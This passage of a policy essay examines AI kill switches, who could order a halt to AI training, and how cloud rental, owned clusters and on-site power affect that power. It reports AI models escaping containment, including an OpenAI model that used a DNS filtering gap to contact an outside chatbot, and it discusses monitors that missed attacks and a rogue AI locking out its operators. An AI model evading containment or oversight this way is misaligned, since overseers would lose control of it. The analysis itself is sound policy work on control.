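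Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that proposals for AI kill switches leave it unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified. The bill names an official, but its definition of an incident is vaguer. It covers a model pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend, which nearly every model sometimes does. A secretary who disliked a company could probably find an incident that technically qualified, and the company's first appeal would be to that same secretary.

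Another objection is that a mandatory switch would give attackers a target. Someone who stole the credentials or impersonated an official could shut down a service that hospitals and banks rely on. In August 2023, people in Poland halted about 20 trains by broadcasting the railway's emergency stop signal, a series of radio tones that the trains obeyed without checking who had sent it. Perez acknowledges the risk and says a system must verify who sent a stop command and whether that person has the authority to give it. The AI being stopped must have no control over either check.

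The risk also depends on how companies build the switch. Under the Act, the secretary sends the company an order and its engineers carry it out, which gives them time to check that the order is real. Developers can already shut down their own models, as Anthropic did in June, and so could attackers who got far enough into a company's systems. A switch that worked automatically within seconds would be more dangerous in the wrong hands, but much more useful against an AI that was copying itself.

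Critics also doubt that a switch would work when it was most needed. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with a rogue AI that has changed its servers' passwords and locked out its operators, a scenario the article dismisses as science fiction. In that case, a shutdown command that depended on those passwords would fail, so a company would need another way to stop the machines, such as a physical one.

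Someone also has to notice the problem. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that OpenAI now requires staff to pause a suspicious agent unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. In a test with 40 simulated attacks, Anthropic's monitors missed 20 of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten. The Act would give a company 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, which is far too long if the secretary is supposed to stop the incident.

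### Will it pass?

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, after which he would have to reintroduce it. His position is improving because House Democrats elected him caucus chair on November 18 and their party will control both chambers next year.

President Trump may be a bigger obstacle. He threatened to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, thinks Trump may have to reconsider on AI, one of the few subjects with support in both parties. Trump has also spoken approvingly, if vaguely, of having a way to stop robots.

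Two related bills would give the government more information but no power to halt AI work. Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days. The FRONTIER Act would require risk assessments and audits. As introduced, it would also bar states from imposing new duties in those areas, which could prevent a state from going further than SB 53. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline in November that would keep more protective state laws.

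### Preparing for a general halt

Some proposals would let governments halt AI development more widely. In July 2026 almost 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called for an international ability to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers accept outside evaluators and agree on checkpoints for dangerous capabilities. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed his proposal the same day, but their endorsements don't oblige them to stop development.

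Peter Barnett and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about human extinction from AI, describe what a halt would require in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025). Governments would have to know where advanced chips are, preferably by concentrating them in registered data centers. They would also need to monitor chip use and be able to verify that chips are off. The proposals also cover chip factories, the spread of model weights, and research that makes training cheaper.

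This would go much further than the AI Kill Switch Act, because inspectors would be involved before anything went wrong. It would also cover an owner that never released a model. Supporters think governments need to prepare early, since finding hundreds of thousands of chips during a crisis could take too long. Opponents can reply that the monitoring would be expensive and intrusive, that rival countries might cheat, and that a government could abuse such detailed control over computing.

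Perez suggests a narrower emergency power. An agency could order computing providers, companies that host models, and operators of the gateways between AI agents and their tools to stop a specified activity that threatens serious, imminent harm. Each order would state the conditions for restarting and expire quickly unless the agency renewed it. The companies would also have to prepare a joint shutdown plan, which partly answers the Brown researchers' criticism that policy proposals neglect how to carry out a stop. But at Colossus 2, an order to Grok's computing provider would go to SpaceX, the company that was refusing to stop.

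In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed building operating licenses into advanced AI chips. A security module on each chip would need a new key from time to time, and the chip would stop working without one. Officials could then halt a cluster by withholding the next key, even if the owner refused to let them in.

Whoever issued the keys could disable clusters worldwide, so a hijacked switch would be far more dangerous than under Lieu's bill. Foreign buyers might well refuse chips that Washington could turn off. Requiring keys would also do little about the chips already installed at Colossus 2. A software update might add a license check to some of them, but SpaceX's own engineers would have to install it.

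## Does owning the hardware weaken the state as well as the cloud provider?

When a developer moves its training runs from rented chips into its own data center, a cloud provider can no longer cut it off. The move may also weaken the government's power over the developer, but only where officials would have relied on the provider's help. Courts, export officials and pollution regulators mostly don't rely on it. The government loses the most power when the developer hasn't broken any law, because a provider can sometimes refuse to host a lawful project that a judge would have no grounds to stop.

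### Why ownership might change little

The government's formal powers apply to companies, people, land and permits, regardless of who owns the chips. An injunction names the developer and its officers, an export letter goes to whoever made the model, and an air permit covers whoever runs the turbines.

An owned site may even be the easier target for the state, because an owner with one big site can't tell officials that somebody else is responsible. A training run on rented hardware can involve a developer in California, a provider in Washington state and a landlord in Virginia, each of which can blame the others. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) also warns that developers could evade rules by splitting their training among several providers.

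Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that most AI chips, weighted by performance, sit in relatively few large data centers. He wants governments to limit direct chip sales to small buyers and steer those buyers toward the cloud, which would keep the hardware where officials can track it. He is concerned about large numbers of small owners, whereas officials could find SpaceX, with its one enormous cluster in Memphis and Southaven, about as easily as Microsoft.

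Cloud providers have also rarely used their power. In Perez's study of 1,213 AI harms, platforms or cloud providers cut off the system in only 34. Providers earn a great deal from their largest tenants and sometimes own shares in them. When Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud providers, became worried about Claude Fable 5 in June, it raised the problem with the White House.

Officials could ask a provider to act, but they couldn't simply order it to. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the government had no explicit authority to require US providers to stop a foreign customer from training a model that might be misused later. Existing powers didn't cover risks from models developed in the US at all.

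### What the government loses

A government request to a cloud provider can be very effective. The provider doesn't need a judge, sworn declarations or proof that irreparable harm is likely before it suspends an account, and it can argue about the contract afterwards.

The provider also knows things that officials don't. Heim and colleagues compare cloud providers to banks, which must check their customers' identities and watch for illicit payments, and to airlines, which must keep passenger records and sometimes refuse boarding. A provider can probably tell a large training run from everyday use of a model by the power use and the traffic between machines. It can also estimate how much computing the run has used. It normally can't see the customer's code or data, so it would know that a very large run was under way but probably not that the model was dangerous.

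At an owned site, the developer is the only company with those records. Heim and colleagues warn that when the provider and the developer are the same firm, or close partners, they have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting." They would apply the same duties to companies that use their own chips, with more outside scrutiny and a whistleblower scheme. Their warning also covers Anthropic's ties with Amazon, so a rented cluster isn't always much more transparent than an owned one.

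On-site power removes another outsider, the utility, which knows how much electricity a site draws and can disconnect it if a court orders that.

The government may also need the owner's models. ESG Dive reports that the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, told the court in the Southaven lawsuit that xAI uses Colossus 2 to train and upgrade its Grok models, including ones the military uses. The Pentagon therefore has an interest in future models as well as current ones. The Justice Department accused the NAACP of trying to "shut off the power supply for artificial-intelligence innovation," according to Mississippi Free Press.

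The department's intervention was unusual. According to Lawfare, when the government steps in to end a citizen suit, it typically says it is already pursuing the polluter itself. The department was not doing so in this case. *Trump Admin Backs Musk in Data Center Fight against NAACP* (Moltzen, 2026) reports that in September the department pressed the judge either to let it join the case or to pause the case while it appealed.

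The Pentagon's dependence on Grok is the best evidence that a government can become unwilling to stop an AI developer. But that dependence comes from buying the model, so the Pentagon would have much the same reason to protect Grok if xAI trained it on rented machines. Ownership makes the problem worse because xAI also runs the power plant, and officials can't act against the plant without affecting a military supplier.

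Barnett expects this kind of dependence to spread as the economy and the military rely more on AI, and he thinks it would be difficult to reverse. He also expects AI companies to gain political influence, but he considers that reversible. Companies rich enough to build their own clusters and power plants tend to have political influence already. According to Daly and Condon's *In boost to Musk, Justice Department seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit* (2026), SpaceX was worth more than $2 trillion in June, and Elon Musk had been the largest donor to President Trump's campaign.

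### One dangerous run at three sites

Suppose a training run has six weeks left. Its agents have twice broken into outside computers, and the company's managers know this but refuse to stop the run. The company, the model and the evidence are the same at each site.

At the first site, the developer rents its chips. A federal official calls the provider, which can suspend the account because hacking violates almost any cloud contract. Amazon gave Parler about a day's notice before suspending its account. But Parler was a small customer, and a provider that earns billions from a tenant might ask for a court order first, to protect itself if the tenant sues. The Justice Department can go to court while the provider decides.

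At the second site, the developer owns the cluster and buys its electricity from the grid. Officials can ask only the developer to stop the run, and it has already refused, so they go to court under the hacking statute. If the developer defies the court's order, the judge can order the utility to disconnect the site, which would end the run immediately if the site has no backup generators.

At the third site, the developer owns the cluster, generates its own power and sells its models to the military. The Justice Department has the same claim as before but may not want to bring it. The hacked organizations could sue under the same statute. A state attorney general might also sue, and the neighbors might sue over the turbines. The developer would answer these suits with a declaration from the Pentagon.

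| Site | Who can act | Authority | Nearest real case | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented cluster | Cloud provider | Its contract | Amazon and Parler, 2021 | About a day |
| Rented cluster | Federal court, if the Justice Department asks | Hacking or fraud statute | Fake vaccine website, 2020 | One weekend |
| Owned, grid power | Federal court, if the Justice Department asks | Hacking or fraud statute | Fake vaccine website, 2020 | One weekend |
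| Owned, grid power | Utility, on a judge's order | All Writs Act | None involving an AI cluster | Unknown |
| Owned, on-site power, military customer | State court, if an attorney general asks | Consumer-protection and nuisance law | Florida and OpenAI, 2026 | No ruling after two months |
| Owned, on-site power, military customer | Federal court, if neighbors ask | Clean Air Act | NAACP and xAI, 2026 | No ruling after five months |
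| Any of the three | The developer | Its own decision | OpenAI, September 2026 | Under three hours |

None of these cases is a close match. The operators of the vaccine website had no Pentagon official to speak for them, and Florida's motion is mainly about a company's future conduct rather than one dangerous run. Their timelines are still useful as rough guides. An export letter could reach all three sites within a day, but it would stop the run only if the developer couldn't continue it without its foreign engineers.

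When the developer has plainly broken the law, the government can halt work on an owned cluster almost as quickly as on a rented one, within a day or two in either case.

Suppose instead that the agents never escaped, but officials believe the finished model will be able to help someone make a pathogen. A provider could still suspend the tenant if its contract lets it act on security risks. The Justice Department would have no obvious claim against a company that owns its hardware. Ownership matters most in this case because a provider can choose to suspend work that the government may have no legal power to stop.

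Even then, the government might not be able to halt a very large tenant's work. The exit terms in Anthropic's leases with SpaceX, for example, are too slow to stop a training run with six weeks left, unless SpaceX could cite a breach.

The long delays at the third site come more from the military customer than from ownership. Without that customer, the Justice Department would have no special reason to hold back, and the EPA could use its emergency power if the turbines' pollution were bad enough. A military customer would probably cause long delays at the first two sites as well. On-site power matters mainly if the developer refuses to obey a court ruling.

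### The owner's own switch

A developer can usually stop its own work faster than anyone else can. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that tracks jobs across the company's research computers and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, gives the same figure. The company designed the system to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models if it goes down itself. OpenAI rents much of its computing but controls this system, so a company with its own chips could build one too.

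The 35-second figure applies to model output. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by attempting tasks and getting feedback, so cutting off its output would stall the training almost at once. In an earlier stage, the model only processes existing text and produces no output, so engineers would have to end that job another way, which might take a few minutes.

OpenAI's older controls did much worse on September 20. A research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numerical ones, and used it to contact an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours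 until someone stopped it by hand. The new system should do better, but it won't have a real test until another model escapes.

If the owner is willing and its switch works, almost all the delay is legal. In the best case for a restraining order, officials learn of the run at 9 a.m. and the judge signs at 6:30 p.m. The switch takes 35 seconds, about a thousandth of that time. Making it faster would save almost no time, but a law that set out in advance when officials could order a pause might save most of a day. The pause could be short, with a hearing to follow.

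*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes accidents, such as many AI agents interacting too fast for people to supervise, from an AI that deliberately resists control. For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers that act without waiting for officials, like the ones that halt stock trading. He thinks companies and governments could install them now with little political difficulty. Stopping an AI that resists would require a planned escalation, in which officials authorize increasingly drastic steps, up to shutting down power.

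He also argues that officials have to remove the threat before they lift the restrictions, or they will face the same threat again. OpenAI did something like this after the September escape. TechSpot reports that the company will not resume training the model involved, and that it planned a new run with better alignment, meaning more work on making the model behave as intended.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already paused some training in August, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Both pauses were the company's own decision. In its safety policy, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" if a model reaches the highest risk level, until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model can reach that level by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given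 only a general goal. Fortune (2026) notes that the promise is voluntary, and reports that some safety experts thought OpenAI's rogue models might already have crossed the company's own red lines.

A willing owner may also be reluctant to stop while its rivals continue, but agreeing to stop together has legal risks. Sam Altman's support for slowing AI development helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit, according to TechSpot.

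### If the owner refuses

If the owner refuses to stop the work, the government can use the owner's off switch only if a judge can make someone press it. Otherwise officials have to cut the power or send agents in, and they will want to do so before the training run finishes. Barnett writes that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run afterwards. Once the model is trained, a site that was too big to hide would no longer matter much, because the model could run elsewhere.

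Officials also could not be sure that the owner had deleted the model. Training normally leaves copies of the weights on many chips and in many checkpoints. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem and adds that a developer could smuggle out its own weights much more easily than an outside thief could.

Inspectors could supply some of the information a cloud provider would have had. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) reports no technological hurdles to periodic inspection and continuous monitoring of data centers, or to building-level controls such as kill switches for the chips. It describes monitoring that relies on special hardware inside the chips, or on software alone, as much less ready.

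The hard part is getting inspectors in before a dispute. An owner that intends to refuse a halt will probably refuse inspectors too, and the Defense Production Act's powers to obtain information expire on December 11. Heim and colleagues suggest licensing the companies that run large clusters and making their access to advanced chips depend on compliance. An owner could ignore the rules and finish its current run, but it would have trouble getting chips for the next one.

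### Foreign owners and sites abroad

The president could stop work at a Memphis cluster more easily if its owner were foreign. The emergency economic law doesn't apply to purely domestic property, but it would cover a foreign company's cluster if he could identify a threat from abroad. The government could also review the company's investment and force it to sell. If a foreign state owned the company, it might claim immunity from US courts, though that immunity usually doesn't cover commercial business. The reaction of the company's home government would probably constrain the president more than immunity would.

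An American developer with its own site abroad is harder for the US government to stop. A US judge can order the company and its officers to end a run in another country, and can jail officers who are in the United States and refuse. But federal agents can't enter the building or cut its power without the host government's help. The host government can do both if its own law allows it and it chooses to.

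Losing the cloud provider as an intermediary matters more abroad than at home. American cloud companies run data centers around the world, and US authorities can pressure them at their headquarters. Heim and colleagues describe how Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018 after the government had trouble getting data that American providers stored overseas. That law covers access to data and doesn't let anyone halt a training run. But a foreign developer that rents from an American provider still depends on a company that US authorities can summon. If the developer trains on its own chips in its own country, US authorities have no provider to summon.

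Washington would then have to rely on diplomacy, limits on future chip sales and, in extreme cases, sabotage or force. Governments may also refuse to let inspectors into military data centers. Barnett takes some encouragement from the START nuclear treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections despite deep distrust. If rivals couldn't trust each other's monitoring of chips, they could, as a last resort, switch the machines off and let the other side's inspectors confirm it.

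### Powerful friends and disfavored companies

Officials who can halt AI work can do so selectively. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that on February 27, 2026, during a dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's systems. In June, his administration used an export directive to take two Anthropic models offline. Three days later, the Justice Department asked a court to let it end the lawsuit over the turbines that power a cluster owned by Musk's company.

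Earthjustice's *Trump Administration Attempts Massive Power Grab in Defense of Musk’s Company, xAI* quotes one of the group's directors, who calls the intervention "a desperate attempt to protect wealthy tech companies." Earthjustice represents the NAACP, so it is not neutral. According to Daly and Condon, the department responds that Mississippi is responsible for the permits and decided that none was needed.

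The two companies' cases are too different to prove favoritism, since one concerns air pollution and the other began with a security researcher's warning about a model. A federal judge's finding of probable retaliation in the earlier dispute is stronger evidence, though an appeals court sided with the military on a parallel order.

Owning its data center would protect a company in Anthropic's position by taking away some of the state's power to act without explaining itself. Anthropic rents a large share of its computing from SpaceX, whose founder has close ties to the president. Officials who wanted to hurt Anthropic could ask SpaceX not to renew the leases without giving a public reason, though there is no public sign that anyone has done this. If Anthropic owned the hardware, officials would need a formal order, which the company could challenge in court.

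The government can also pressure companies through its purchases. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* reports that proposed procurement rules would require AI vendors to grant the government irrevocable rights to any lawful use. A company that sells to the government is equally exposed to this pressure whether it owns or rents its hardware.

A law could limit punitive halts by listing the facts that justify one, requiring a written order and giving the company a hearing within days. Those safeguards would do nothing about a dangerous developer that officials choose to protect. Someone outside the federal government has to be able to sue that developer, as the NAACP did at Southaven. If the Justice Department wins its argument that it can end such lawsuits, people living near the turbines would have to rely on Mississippi's regulators, who told xAI it didn't need a permit.
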